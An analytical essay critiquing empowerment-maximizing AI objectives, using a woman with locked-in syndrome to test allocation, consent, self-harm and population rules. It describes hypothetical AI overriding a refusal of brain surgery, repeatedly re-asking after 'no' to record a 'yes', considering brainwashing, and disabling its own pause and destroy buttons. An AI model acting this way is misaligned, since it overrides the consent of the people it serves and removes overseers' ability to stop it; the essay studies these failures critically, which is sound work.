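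Heitzig and Potham draw particular attention to a person's last bit of choice. They prove that the AI cannot make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 by raising $k$ other people from 1 bit each to any level, provided that

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

When $\xi$ is 1, $k$ is 1. If the woman and one other locked-in person can each answer yes or no, nothing the AI could do for the other person would justify taking away her ability to answer. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have some choices that other people's interests cannot override.

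How well this protects her depends on who would benefit from her loss. Taking away her last bit raises the sum by 0.5. Each able-bodied person with 10 bits contributes only 1/1,024 to the sum, so even making 512 of them all-powerful would not outweigh her loss. But if her equipment would raise two other locked-in people from 1 bit to 3 bits each, their gains would lower the sum by 0.75, and the AI would take the equipment. With $\xi$ at 2, at least four such people would have to gain to outweigh her loss. This protection falls short of a right in the usual sense, which doesn't lapse because two or four neighbours would benefit. The protection is also weakest among the people who need it most, since many people with a single bit would compete for the same equipment on a ward for locked-in patients.

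The rule also treats taking a bit away the same as failing to provide it. Raising somebody from 0 to 1 bit lowers the sum by 0.5, twice as much as the woman's second bit does. If a brain-computer interface could give a person in the completely locked-in state one reliable yes-or-no answer for 10 units, that person would come before her.

Able-bodied people have their own reason to object to the inequality-averse rule. An AI following it would be willing to halve the options of 255 able-bodied people, from 1,024 to 512 each, to raise the woman from 1 bit to 2. It would also spend the 10 units of money on her rather than on the ten even if she gained only a seventieth of a bit and they would have gained 700 times as much in total.

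In *Equality of What?* (1979), Amartya Sen made a similar criticism of *leximin*, the rule that puts the worst-off person first and looks at the next worst-off only to break a tie. He objected that leximin takes no account of how much people gain or lose, or of how many of them there are. If one person has 3 units of well-being and another has 2, leximin ranks this above 10 and 1, and also above 4 and 1, although the first person loses 7 units in one case and only 1 in the other. The inequality-averse rule ranks them the same way if the units are bits and $\xi$ is 1, but its sums, where lower is better, are 0.375 for 3 and 2, 0.501 for 10 and 1, and 0.5625 for 4 and 1. The sums depend on the size of the loss, so a large enough loss to enough people can outweigh a gain to the worst off.

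Sen reports a proof that if a rule gives a worse-off person priority over any one better-off person, it must give that person priority over any number of them, as full leximin does. The proof assumes two ordinary conditions: the rule must work for every possible set of scores, and its ranking of two situations must depend only on the scores in those situations. A rule that lets the number of people affected count must therefore also let the size of gains count, even between two people. The inequality-averse rule does this, which is why it can protect the woman's last bit against one neighbour without protecting it against any number of them.

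### When the same money buys her less

Heitzig and Potham also ask how an AI would divide a sum of money between two people. They show that it would generally split the money equally if each person's bits rise in proportion to the money, rise more and more slowly as the money increases, or speed up only mildly. They consider a proportional rise plausible because a person can pay others to make independent choices in her favour.

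A simple model supports this. In it, the world has many yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is open. Somebody controls each feature and sets it by tossing a coin, unless a person gives them one unit of resources to set it as that person wishes. Each possible goal requires some of these features to be set a certain way. The equal split is still best in this model, even when the AI gives more weight to simple goals than to elaborate ones.

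The result changes when returns rise steeply. If bits grow with the square of the money and there is one unit to share, the AI gives all of it to one person. In another of the paper's examples, with a slightly different curve, one person gets about 14 per cent and the other gets the rest. Equipment for disabled people often has steep returns, because half an eye tracker is useless. Suppose two locked-in people have 1 bit each, and there is enough money for one eye tracker, which would raise its owner to 4 bits. Splitting the money would leave the sum at 1, while buying the tracker for either person would reduce it to about 0.56. Under this rule, the AI would buy the tracker but be indifferent about who gets it.

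All these results assume that both people turn money into power in the same way. When one of them is disabled, that is often untrue, and Sen built an influential argument on this difference. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility, or satisfaction, from any income as another person, whom he called a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian wants the largest total utility, and so divides the money so that one more unit would add the same utility to either person. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the pleasure-wizard gets two thirds of the money. The disabled person then has a smaller income and would get less satisfaction even from an equal one.

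Sen's objection applies only to people who have less total utility and also gain less from an extra unit of money. If a person with less total utility gains more from the money, a utilitarian will favour her. The objection does not require that the worse-off person always come first. Anyone who gives some weight to her disadvantage, as well as to the size of the gain, has already departed from utilitarianism.

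Two other approaches also failed Sen's test. John Rawls judged people's advantage by their *primary goods*, such as rights, income and opportunities, so a disability would give someone with an ordinary income no extra claim. An AI that split money equally between the woman and an able-bodied person, regardless of what each could do with it, would face the same objection. Equalizing total satisfaction does better for an unhappy disabled person, but offers nothing to a cheerful one who is already as satisfied as everyone else. Sen thought the cheerful person still had a claim to help, and concluded that all these views were missing something. He proposed looking at *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, get enough food and take part in the life of the community.

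Empowerment has the same advantage as capability here. Being content with her life does not raise a woman's score, so she keeps her claim to a device. But Sen also said at the end of the lecture that an index of capabilities could be used as utilitarians use utility, judging each claim by how much it would add to the index. Measuring capability instead of satisfaction therefore does not by itself correct the fault he found in adding up.

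How far adding up bits repeats the fault depends on how the disability affects what money can buy. Suppose the AI divides 10 units of money between the woman and one able-bodied man, and neither has any power apart from what the money buys. In one case, each unit buys him one bit and her half a bit. In the other, each unit buys, on average, one option for him and half an option for her.

| Rule | Her share if a unit buys her half as many bits | Her share if a unit buys her half as many options |
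|---|---|---|
| Counting options | 0 | 0 |
| Adding up bits | 0 | 5 |
| Inequality-averse rule, $\xi = 1$ | 6 | 5.9 |
| Equal scores for both | 6.7 | 6.7 |

If her money buys half as many bits as the man's, maximizing total bits leaves her with nothing, which is an extreme form of Sen's case. If her money buys half as many options, she gets an equal share, because bits are the logarithm of options. With the same amount of money as the man, she has exactly one bit less than he does, whatever the amount, so the next unit of money adds as many bits to her score as to his. She therefore stays one bit behind, and the rule gives her nothing extra to make up for it.

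Locked-in syndrome looks more like the case in which money buys fewer bits. With an hour of a helper's full attention, the woman can send only about 2 per cent as many bits as an ordinary person could. If the AI were buying helpers' time to maximize the total number of bits people could send, it would buy that time for people who can speak.

Sen expressed his concern as a test called the *weak equity axiom*. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, the first must not receive less income than the second. Matsuyama, in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, notes that a rule that equalizes marginal utility fails this test, and proves that two rules aimed at equal capabilities pass it. One minimizes the difference between two people's capabilities, and the other maximizes the set of things that both can do.

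In one of Matsuyama's examples, the disadvantaged person needs twice as many goods as the other to have the same capabilities. Minimizing the difference between their capabilities and maximizing the capabilities they have in common both give that person 6.7 of 10 units, the share that equalizes scores in the table. In another example, money expands the two people's capabilities in different directions. The first rule then gives the disadvantaged person 6.15 units, and the second gives 5.71. With 5.71 units, the disadvantaged person has more goods than the other but still has less freedom. A rule that passes the weak equity test guarantees the disadvantaged person at least as much money as the other, which may not be enough for equal power.

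The inequality-averse rule does not always pass. Suppose the man and the woman start with equal power, and each unit gives him one bit and her half a bit. She gets 6 units out of 10, but if there are only 4 units to share, they get 2 each. If there are 2, she gets two thirds of a unit and he gets the rest, and with 1 unit or less, he gets everything. The rule gives priority to people who have less power. Since these two start level, the first unit goes to him because it gives him more, and she gains priority only after he has pulled ahead. In the opening example she starts nine bits behind, so she would get all 10 units if they were shared between her and any one of the able-bodied people, even if each unit gave her half as much.

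A short life expectancy can also reduce what money buys for a severely disabled person, because she has less time to use it. The inequality-averse rule combines people's scores at each moment and then combines the moments. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, in which the AI first works out each person's power over the rest of her life, and suggest that it could discount her future according to her life expectancy. If a woman with ALS is likely to die within a few years, a heavier discount would reduce the value of equipment built to last twenty years. Yet she may need it sooner than someone whose condition is stable, because she is losing the movements she now uses to communicate.

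### When adding up bits favours her

Adding up bits can favor people with few options. Doubling someone's options adds one bit whether she goes from two to four or from one million to two million. Adding two options may take few resources, while adding a million may take many, so an AI that simply adds up bits can have good reason to help the person with the fewest options first.

Suppose a camera can detect which of 16 items in a column on a screen the woman is looking at. She could then choose among 16 outcomes at a time instead of two, a gain of 3 bits. An able-bodied person with 1,024 outcomes would need 8,192 for the same gain. If each bit for an able-bodied person costs one unit, as in the opening example, the AI should buy the camera if it costs less than 3 units. An AI that counted options instead of bits would refuse at almost any price, because the camera adds only 14 options, while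 one unit spent on the able-bodied person adds 1,024.

The price matters much less under the inequality-averse rule. The camera lowers the sum by about 0.44, nearly 900 times as much as one more bit for an able-bodied person, so the AI would still buy it for 10 units, or for several hundred. An AI that adds up bits would buy her the cheap camera but stop once her next bit cost more than someone else's. That policy would work well for people whose disabilities are cheap to work around, but someone who needed an expensive implant to gain the same 3 bits would go without.

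The opening example also assumes that able-bodied people have a lot to gain, so many real choices might favour her more. If the AI counts only what people can express through their behaviour, money may do little for someone who already makes decisions at about 10 bits a second, because that limit comes mostly from the person. No one can gain much, either, when the list of outcomes is short and most people can already reach everything on it.

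With 1,024 room states, an ordinary person's one-second wait keeps their goal-attainment power only 0.03 bits below the maximum. If 10 units would make the woman as fast as an ordinary person, she would gain 1.42 bits, while spending the same money to remove the one-second wait for ten ordinary people would gain them 0.29 bits in total. An AI that adds up bits would therefore give her the money, and the inequality-averse rule would favor her by a wider margin. An AI that counts options would also choose her, because the sum inside the logarithm, which works as a count of the goals a person can effectively reach, would rise by about 629 for her and by about 204 for the ten together.

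This is the situation Sen described, in which a person is worse off in total but still gains more from the next unit of money. Measuring people by his basic capabilities would often produce it, because most able-bodied people can already move about and take part in community life. But he admitted that combining these capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights would depend partly on a society's conventions. If an AI relied on a short list of capabilities to treat disabled people fairly, somebody would have to decide how to weigh them. Empowerment appealed to its proponents partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

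Counting options, adding up bits and the inequality-averse rule all respond only to changes in people's scores. Each would therefore give nothing to a person whose score no amount of money can raise, even if the money could make her far more comfortable.

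## When a person refuses treatment that would add options

An AI that maximizes empowerment can trade a person's safety for more options as readily as it trades money, which the person may not want. Suppose the woman with locked-in syndrome has 1 bit of empowerment, a single yes-or-no choice, and can expect to live another 20 years. A brain implant would give her 8 bits, enough to choose among 256 outcomes, for the same 20 years, but she might die in the operation. She understands the offer and refuses it by looking down, her signal for no.

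Suppose too that the AI decides whether the operation goes ahead. Its objective does not require her consent. Her refusal matters only through its effect on her score, so the AI estimates how much ignoring her would lower that score, and operates if the implant would raise it by more.

### The chance of survival at which the AI operates

An AI that adds up bits over the years expects 20 bits if it leaves her alone, one for each year. If it operates and her chance of survival is $p$, it expects 8 bits a year for 20 years with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, because death counts as 0 bits. Suppose it also charges itself 1 bit for ignoring her, as though she had lost her only choice for a year. It operates if

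$$160p - 1 > 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{21}{160} \approx 13\%$$

The AI would therefore send her to surgery against her will even if she had six chances in seven of dying.

Her refusal barely changes this figure. Without the penalty for overriding her, the threshold would be 12.5 per cent. If she had asked for the operation and the AI applied a 1-bit penalty for denying it, the threshold would be 11.9 per cent. So her answer changes the AI's decision only when her chance of survival is between 11.9 and 13.1 per cent. Below that range the AI would deny her the implant even if she asked for it, and above it the AI would operate even if she refused.

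The inequality-averse rule, which gives more weight to gains by people who have least, is more cautious. To compare whole futures, Heitzig and Potham extend it from people to time and chance:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \gamma^{t}\, 2^{-\eta P_t}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is everyone's combined power at time $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later years. The parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly the rule prefers steady power to power that comes and goes, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it avoids gambles. When there is only one person, $P_t$ is $\xi$ times her bits. With every parameter at 1, the AI tries to minimize the expected sum of 2 to the power of minus her bits, year by year. A year in which she is dead adds 1 to that sum, a year with her single choice adds 1/2, and a year with the implant adds 1/256. Leaving her alone for 20 years gives 10, so the AI operates if

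$$\frac{20p}{256} + 20(1-p) < 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{128}{255} \approx 50\%$$

If the AI also counts ignoring her as the loss of her only choice for a year, the operation's sum rises by 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 53 per cent. Strictly, Heitzig and Potham's discount factor must be slightly below 1, but discounting shrinks both sides equally, so the 50 per cent threshold doesn't change.

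The thresholds differ because the inequality-averse rule limits how much a gain can be worth. Going from 1 bit to 0 raises a year's term by 1/2, and even infinite power could lower it by only 1/2, so the AI will not accept worse than even odds of survival, however good the implant is. An AI that adds up bits has no such limit. One that counts options is even more reckless and would operate with a 1 in 128 chance of survival.

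The table leaves out the small charge for ignoring her and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold when adding up bits | Threshold under the inequality-averse rule |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 12.5% | 50% |
| The implant gives 3 bits | 33% | 57% |
| The implant gives 100 bits | 1% | 50% |
| She has 4 bits now | 50% | 94% |
| She has 0 bits now | Any chance | Any chance |

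Under either rule, a person is safer if she has more to lose. Someone in the completely locked-in state has nothing to lose by this measure, so any chance of success justifies the operation, and she cannot refuse it.

The 50 per cent depends on parameters that nobody has measured. In this example, only the product of $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ matters. If the product is $m$, the threshold is

$$p^{*} = \frac{1-2^{-m}}{1-2^{-8m}}$$

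It is 31 per cent when $m$ is 0.5 and 75 per cent when $m$ is 2. As $m$ approaches 0, the percentage falls towards 12.5, the figure we get by adding up bits. Heitzig and Potham set $\eta$ to 1.1 and $\xi$ to 1 in the simulation in their 2025 paper. Those values would give 53 per cent.

The value assigned to death matters as much. If death counted as minus 1 bit, the thresholds would be 22 and 75 per cent. At 0 bits, death scores the same as surviving the operation fully conscious but completely locked in, so $p$ is the chance that she survives and the implant works.

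Removing the dead from the list of people would be far worse. Under the inequality-averse rule, a person who is no longer on the list adds nothing to the sum, just like a person with infinite power, so the AI would prefer her death to her survival. Designers who use this rule therefore have to keep the dead on the list at a low score.

### The price of a refusal

The charge of 1 bit comes from a general formula. A person with $k$ options has $\log_2 k$ bits. If the AI ignores one of those options, she has $k-1$ left, and she has lost

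$$\log_2 k - \log_2 (k-1) = \log_2 \frac{k}{k-1}$$

With two options the loss is 1 bit, with four it is 0.42, and with 4,096 it is 0.00035. An AI that counted this loss would have much less reason to respect an able-bodied person's refusal than the locked-in woman's. The implant would also give it less reason to respect her next refusal, because with 256 options the loss would be 0.0056 bits, less than a hundredth of what it is now.

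The amount of empowerment at stake also depends on which outcomes the AI lists. If the only outcomes are having the operation and not having it, $k$ is 2. If the list includes every message she could send in a minute, $k$ is 4,096, and the same downward look makes almost no difference to her empowerment. The formula doesn't distinguish between refusing brain surgery and refusing a cup of tea in either case.

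The inequality-averse rule also lets the AI make up for one person's lost option by giving options to someone else. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when $k$ is large, taking one of a person's $k$ options can be offset by giving two more to another person who has $k$, or five more to someone who has twice as many.

Even a 1-bit penalty for ignoring the woman's answer may be too high by the measure's own logic. Channel capacity describes what a person's future actions can achieve. Once she has looked down, ignoring her does not reduce what she can signal tomorrow. An AI that looked only forward would therefore apply no penalty, unless it had committed beforehand to following her answer or expected the override to have later effects.

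Designers could raise the penalty for overriding her refusal, but it would have to be very large to work as a veto. If she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the operation, operating is worth 124 bits more than leaving her alone. The penalty would have to exceed 124 bits, even though she would have only 20 bits over the rest of her life without the implant. A better implant would require a still larger penalty. A real veto would have to be a separate rule that no number of bits can outweigh, and the objective contains no such rule.

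### Why protecting the last bit does not help

Heitzig and Potham's protection of a person's last bit of choice doesn't settle this case, even though the woman has only one. It covers only trades between people at the same moment, and here the AI would be trading her present choice for her own future choices.

Suppose the operation is certain to succeed, but the AI takes away her only choice for the first year by overriding her. That year's term rises from 1/2 to 1, a loss of 0.5. In each later year, the implant lowers the term from 1/2 to 1/256, a gain of 0.496. It takes two later years to outweigh the loss, and she has 19.

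Stronger aversion to changes over time could block the trade. Nineteen later years would no longer be enough if the product of $\xi$ and $\eta$ were at least $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3. But then the AI would also reject an operation she wanted unless her chance of survival was above about 90 per cent, because the higher setting protects her present power whether or not she wants to risk it.

### Trust, commitments and confirmation

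A better defence of the objective is that if people know an AI overrides refusals, every choice they make later is weaker. Heitzig and Potham's measure can represent this because it models people as adapting to what they have seen the AI do. If other patients conclude that their answers make no difference, they may stop answering carefully, and their power falls.

This can be a large loss. At a 90 per cent chance of survival, an AI that adds up bits would not force treatment on the woman if doing so meant that seven other locked-in patients would each lose their only bit for 20 years. Under the inequality-averse rule, one such patient would be enough.

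But most of this protection disappears if the AI still obeys everyday requests and overrides only the rare refusals that would give up many options. If each of the other patients lost only a tenth of a bit, it would take more than 62 of them to stop an AI that adds up bits, or 12 under the inequality-averse rule. The woman's own distrust would do little to stop an AI that adds up bits, because overriding her would raise the total even if she ended up with only about 1.2 of the promised 8 bits. If nobody else found out about the override, other people's trust would not fall, so this protection works only where people can see what the AI does.

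Heitzig and Potham also derive a reason for the AI to make binding commitments. A person can plan better when she knows how the AI will react, so a commitment makes her better able to reach her goals. In their 2025 model, the AI assumes people expect the worst of any action it has not ruled out, which gives it another reason to rule some out.

However, Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single, perfectly rational person, the AI's best commitment is to the plan it would have followed anyway. In the woman's case, that could mean announcing in advance that it will operate whenever her chance of survival is above the threshold. She would then know what to expect without being any more able to stop it.

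They also argue that the AI will eventually obey after asking for confirmation. By their formula, a helper who reads 70 per cent of the woman's signals correctly should ask for confirmation twice, assuming a discount of 1 per cent per step. If the first reading and both confirmations agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time.

The eventual obedience comes mostly from the model's setup. The AI must commit to doing one of two things once the person has ordered and confirmed it, and it decides only how many confirmations to require. Its objective counts only the person's present power, and the model ends when the AI obeys, so no order can leave her with less power later. The theorem therefore does not cover a case like the woman's, in which refusing the operation loses her 7 bits of power a year for 20 years if it would succeed.

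Heitzig and Potham also give a simpler reason for obedience, outside the theorem. If the AI never obeyed, the person could not attain the goal. That is true of her goal of avoiding surgery, but the AI's list also includes hundreds of goals that she could reach only with the implant.

An AI that expected a refusal to lead to a worse outcome could also misuse confirmation. In the theorem, either answer needs the same number of confirmations. Suppose instead that the AI accepted a single yes but asked again after every no. If it misread one signal in ten, it would more likely than not record a yes within seven questions, even if the person refused every time.

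A stronger point in her favour is that she can refuse surgery today and still accept it next year, whereas surgery is irreversible. Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible action leaves a person with the decision for longer. If the AI counts this open choice as an extra bit in every year it waits, the thresholds rise to 25 per cent when it adds up bits and 75 per cent under the inequality-averse rule. This is the accounting most favourable to her so far, but it would still let the AI operate on her if the surgery were fairly safe.

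Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose each action with a probability that increases with the action's value, rather than always choosing the highest-valued action, because their measure may leave out something important. This gives her little protection. With the setting from their 2025 simulation and the inequality-averse rule, an AI that thought she had a 30 per cent chance of survival, well below the threshold, would still operate about 16 per cent of the time. If it chose again each month with the same probability, it would probably operate within five months. At a 90 per cent chance of survival, it would operate almost every time.

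They also mention using the measure as a constraint, so that the AI could pursue some other aim on condition that human power does not fall. This would suit her better, because leaving her with 1 bit meets the condition and the AI would have no reason to press the implant on her. It would not work as well for a woman with ALS, whose power falls as she loses movement. The only way to meet the condition might be to replace what she loses, which would again give the AI a reason to override her.

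### Self-harm and the off switch

A person might also want something that would end her power. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. In a coma, the person can attain only one goal, staying alive, so she has 0 bits of power. Having the pill slightly increases her power as long as she doesn't take it, because it gives her one more option.

The AI compares the small gain from having the pill with the large loss from taking it. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person has 100 options, and the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent per step. It provides the pill only if the chance that she will take it is below about one in a million at each step. The AI would thus withhold the pill from anyone who wants it. Heitzig and Potham expect it to treat other means of self-harm the same way. These would presumably include a switch that let the woman turn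 off her own ventilator.

The limit is much looser for a person with few options. If she has only two, under the same formula the AI would provide the pill as long as the chance that she will take it is below about 1 in 300 per step, at the most favourable setting. That is more than 3,000 times the risk it would accept for the person with 100 options, because the pill adds more to a short list of options and the coma takes less away. So the AI would guard a disabled woman's life less strictly than an able-bodied person's, regardless of how much either of them wants to live.

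If she could not refuse the operation, she might at least try to stop the AI. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help.

The exception is a person who depends on the AI for nearly everything. In one of the paper's examples, she has 100 options with the AI's help, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that she will pause it and a 1 per cent chance that she will destroy it. The AI disables both the pause and destroy buttons only if she would have about one option without it. This is an edge case in the model, but it describes a woman with locked-in syndrome quite well if the AI is the only thing that reads her eye movements.

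### The debate under Cannell's essay

The conflict between people's power and their wishes came up almost as soon as Jacob Cannell published *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Steven Byrnes put it most clearly, arguing that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, even if evolution gave them those wants because they tend to bring power. An AI that aims only to increase people's power will therefore pursue things for them that they don't want. Byrnes later set out his wider disagreements with Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022).

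Cannell answered with his distinction between short-term wants, which the AI might sacrifice, and long-term values, which power would serve. But the woman's refusal doesn't fit this distinction, because she could have a settled wish about how to spend the next 20 years and the AI would still have operated on her.

Byrnes also asked how the formula would distinguish between two ways of empowering a person. On Monday, the AI might gather resources to give her on Tuesday, or it might brainwash her into wanting more power, so that she gathers more herself. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would do better to create the wealth itself. That seems right about wealth, but when the obstacle is the woman's own refusal, changing her mind might be the method with the fewest drawbacks for the AI, because it would avoid both the penalty for ignoring her and the loss of other patients' trust. In his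 essay, Cannell himself calls using clever words to influence people towards greater power "fairly low hanging fruit".

A commenter called JenniferRM raised the case of a person who decides to die after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell agreed that an AI aiming only at that person's empowerment would never favor that choice. He suggested that the person might by then be so powerful that the AI's goal no longer mattered, or that an AI that empowered all of humanity might tolerate some suicides because they would barely reduce total empowerment.

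The first of these would not help someone who can only move her eyes. The second is doubtful, because an AI that maximizes a total compares the available totals and would count even a small loss against an option. Someone replying in the same thread argued more broadly that the proposal has already failed if a person has to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, and added that such an AI would object to any reduction in power, however small. The woman who refuses the implant would also have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it, though she has no wish to die.

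Zhao, in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, called the suicide example a critical problem and gave it as one reason he decided against a research project on human empowerment. He also offered milder examples, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept having fewer options as a result. Cannell replied that most such choices exchange one kind of power for another, since the submarine trip also brings knowledge and a good story. He acknowledged that some do not, such as eating an expensive meal alone at home.

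Cannell argued that the suicide example supports empowerment, because any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. He imagined Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted somebody to stop him, and Cannell held that this earlier wish outweighs the later one. He added that nearly everyone who wants to die would prefer to have their suffering removed, if they believed that was possible. Zhao answered that several countries allow euthanasia, and that he thought it was the right choice in some situations.

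Bob's case relies on what Bob wanted before the accident, so anyone who argues from it accepts that wishes matter and disputes only which ones should count. Many healthy people might say they would risk almost anything to escape locked-in syndrome, and Cannell's reasoning could do real harm if it let a woman's opinion from before her stroke overrule the one she holds after years of living with the syndrome. The comparison with Bob also works only if something is wrong with her later judgement. The tumour caused Bob's wish to die, and removing it would change his mind. A woman who calmly refuses an implant may have no depression or pain for the AI to relieve, and if she does, relieving it may not change her answer.

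## Low capacity as a defect to repair or prevent

An AI that judges a group of people by how much power they have can raise the group's score in two ways. It can give more power to someone who has little, for example by operating on the woman with locked-in syndrome, or it can arrange for the group not to include her.

Suppose she has 1 bit of empowerment and shares a house with a man who has 10. The table gives the sum of their bits, the average, and the total under the inequality-averse rule, which gives more weight to people with little power.

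| Rule | Both alive | She is not on the list | She has died but stays on the list at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Inequality-averse total | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If she dies and is taken off the list, the average nearly doubles and the inequality-averse total rises from about 1 to 10, while only the sum falls. Keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits helps, because all three figures then fall when she dies. But this protects her only because she has one bit to lose. If she were completely locked in and scored 0, the sum, average and inequality-averse total would be 10, 5 and 0 both before and after her death, so an AI following any of these rules would be indifferent to whether she lived.

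These results come from applying the formulas to two people, and Heitzig and Potham do not report them. They leave population questions open. They expect problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human in "very large contexts", but such problems already arise in a house with two people.

The sum seems to treat her best only because the example assumes that her care takes no empowerment from anyone else. Suppose that looking after her lowers the empowerment of ten other people by a fifth of a bit each. If she died, they would gain 2 bits in total and she would lose 1, so the sum would rise even if the dead were still counted. The inequality-averse rule protects her much better. If each of the ten has about 10 bits, her death adds 0.5 to the quantity the AI tries to keep small, and their gains together subtract only about 0.001.

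Political philosophers have long argued about a similar calculation. Social contract theory treats society as an agreement that people make for their mutual advantage. Silvers and Stein, in *Disability and the Social Contract*, ask why productive people would agree to cooperate with someone who contributes nothing. Nussbaum's *As deficiências e o contrato social*, a Portuguese version of her work on the subject, opens with a passage by the contract theorist David Gauthier. He wrote that talk of helping disabled people lead productive lives hides an issue nobody wants to face, because the services they need can cost more than anything they could produce. An AI that adds up bits would readily make this comparison, counting options instead of products.

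### Births

The inequality-averse rule counts every birth as a loss. Under one of its axioms, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, so adding anyone less powerful must lower it. If the man with 10 bits lives alone, the total is 10. Adding a second person with 10 bits lowers it to 9, while adding a person with 1 bit instead lowers it to about 1. The person with 1 bit adds 512 times as much as the second person with 10 bits to the quantity the AI tries to keep small. So the AI would rather prevent the birth of one severely disabled child than the births of 500 able-bodied ones.

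An AI that maximizes the average would object only to people who would score below it, and one that maximizes the sum would welcome anyone with a positive score, as long as caring for them didn't lower other people's scores by more. But if parents will have exactly one child and can choose between an embryo that would grow up to have 10 bits of empowerment and one that would have 1, an AI following any of the three rules would favour the first. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued for a similar principle in 2001, that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. His principle is about well-being, though, and two children with very different numbers of options might have equally good lives.

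Keeping the dead on the list protected the woman from being killed, but it makes the problem with births worse. Everyone who is born eventually dies, and from then on the AI counts them as a person with no power. Suppose that the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, all the rule's parameters are 1, and a child will have 10 bits for 80 years. The child's life adds about 0.05 to the quantity the AI tries to keep small, and being dead afterwards adds about 45. For a child with 1 bit, the figures are 28 and 45. The AI now objects strongly to both births, so its objection to the disabled child's is only about 1.6 times as strong.

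Designers could avoid this by also listing everyone who might ever be born, at 0 bits. Every birth would then count as an improvement, even the birth of a child with 1 bit. But the AI would have a reason to produce as many people as possible, and nobody could complete the list. A more modest fix would be to forbid the AI to influence who is born, but this would have to be a separate rule, like a veto over surgery.

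In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell found it plausible that an AI maximizing human empowerment would favor people moving their minds onto computers and a smaller biological population. He saw the shrinking population as the continuation of a trend in wealthy, educated societies, not as a fault in his proposal. He also wrote that an AI serving a narrowly defined set of people might try to end reproduction, though he expected this to matter less if the AI served humanity in general.

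Judgements about disabled lives already affect who is born and who survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), the assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to high abortion rates after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, and to doctors denying life-saving treatment to infants who have it. An AI that treated a low empowerment score as a bad outcome could act in the same way if it had some influence over prenatal testing.

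### Who gets on the list

An AI that adds up people's scores must first decide whose to include. Cannell suggests recognizing agents as systems whose actions have a high channel capacity to future states of the world. He wanted a broad definition that might include animals and aliens as well as humans. But any cut-off based on capacity excludes the people with the least capacity first, and it might exclude the woman while counting a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, because the vacuum can steer itself to many places in a minute.

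An AI that left her off the list would have no particular reason to harm her, but also no reason to send her a nurse. It could leave her off even if nobody had chosen a cut-off. Steven Byrnes raised this danger in a comment under Cannell's essay. He wrote that the thought of someone else being helpless can be unpleasant, and that a person can get rid of it by helping, by avoiding the thought, or by ceasing to regard the other as someone who matters. He saw no clear way to make sure that an AI trained to care about people's power would help.

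Cannell described disability directly in another forum discussion, in late 2022. A commenter had pointed out that people often give up options for safety, such as by fencing off stairs, restricting dangerous drugs and shielding electrical sockets. Cannell replied that such a fence can be empowering, because "death or disability are (maximally, and extremely) disempowering". He seems to have meant that death takes away all of a person's power and disability most of it. When the commenter objected that this requires a model of human irrationality, Cannell gave the example of a child who doesn't understand what the fence is for. In his view, the AI should use its own, better model of the world to work out the child's empowerment, and put up the fence.

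Almost anyone would put up the fence, and Cannell was talking about preventing an accident, which is a separate question from whether disabled people should exist. A parent can want to keep a child from a paralysing fall and also be glad that a paralysed child was born. An AI can make this distinction only if its rule for combining people's scores does. If the rule is a sum, a fall that takes a child from 10 bits to 1 lowers the total by 9, while the existence of a child with 1 bit raises it by 1. If the rule is an average or an inequality-averse total, both the fall and the birth lower the result.

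His remark is also too broad. Locked-in syndrome prevents a person from bringing about most outcomes on any long list, but many disabilities do not. A deaf person who signs can choose among about as many messages as a hearing person can, and whether other people understand those messages depends on whether they have learned to sign.

### A threshold, and Sesha Kittay

Martha Nussbaum also thinks it is bad for a person to be able to do very little, but she concludes that a just society owes everyone a minimum level of each capability people need to flourish, even if they cannot contribute anything in return or help set the terms of cooperation. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the book that Silvers and Stein review, she lists ten such capabilities, including life and bodily health.

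On this view, a person's low score gives her a claim on everyone else. Her death would not satisfy that claim, because she would not have received what she was owed. In the population examples, the AI goes wrong because it uses one number both to decide what people are owed and to judge how good the world is. That number improves when a person with a low score is absent from the population, even though nobody has received anything.

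Once a person is above a threshold, she also has no further claim to have her capabilities raised, at least as a matter of basic justice. Empowerment has no such threshold. A healthy person with 10 bits could have 11, and in Cannell's picture of the future every biological body is a handicap. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish between treating a disability and improving a healthy person, so an AI that regarded the woman as defective would eventually regard everyone that way.

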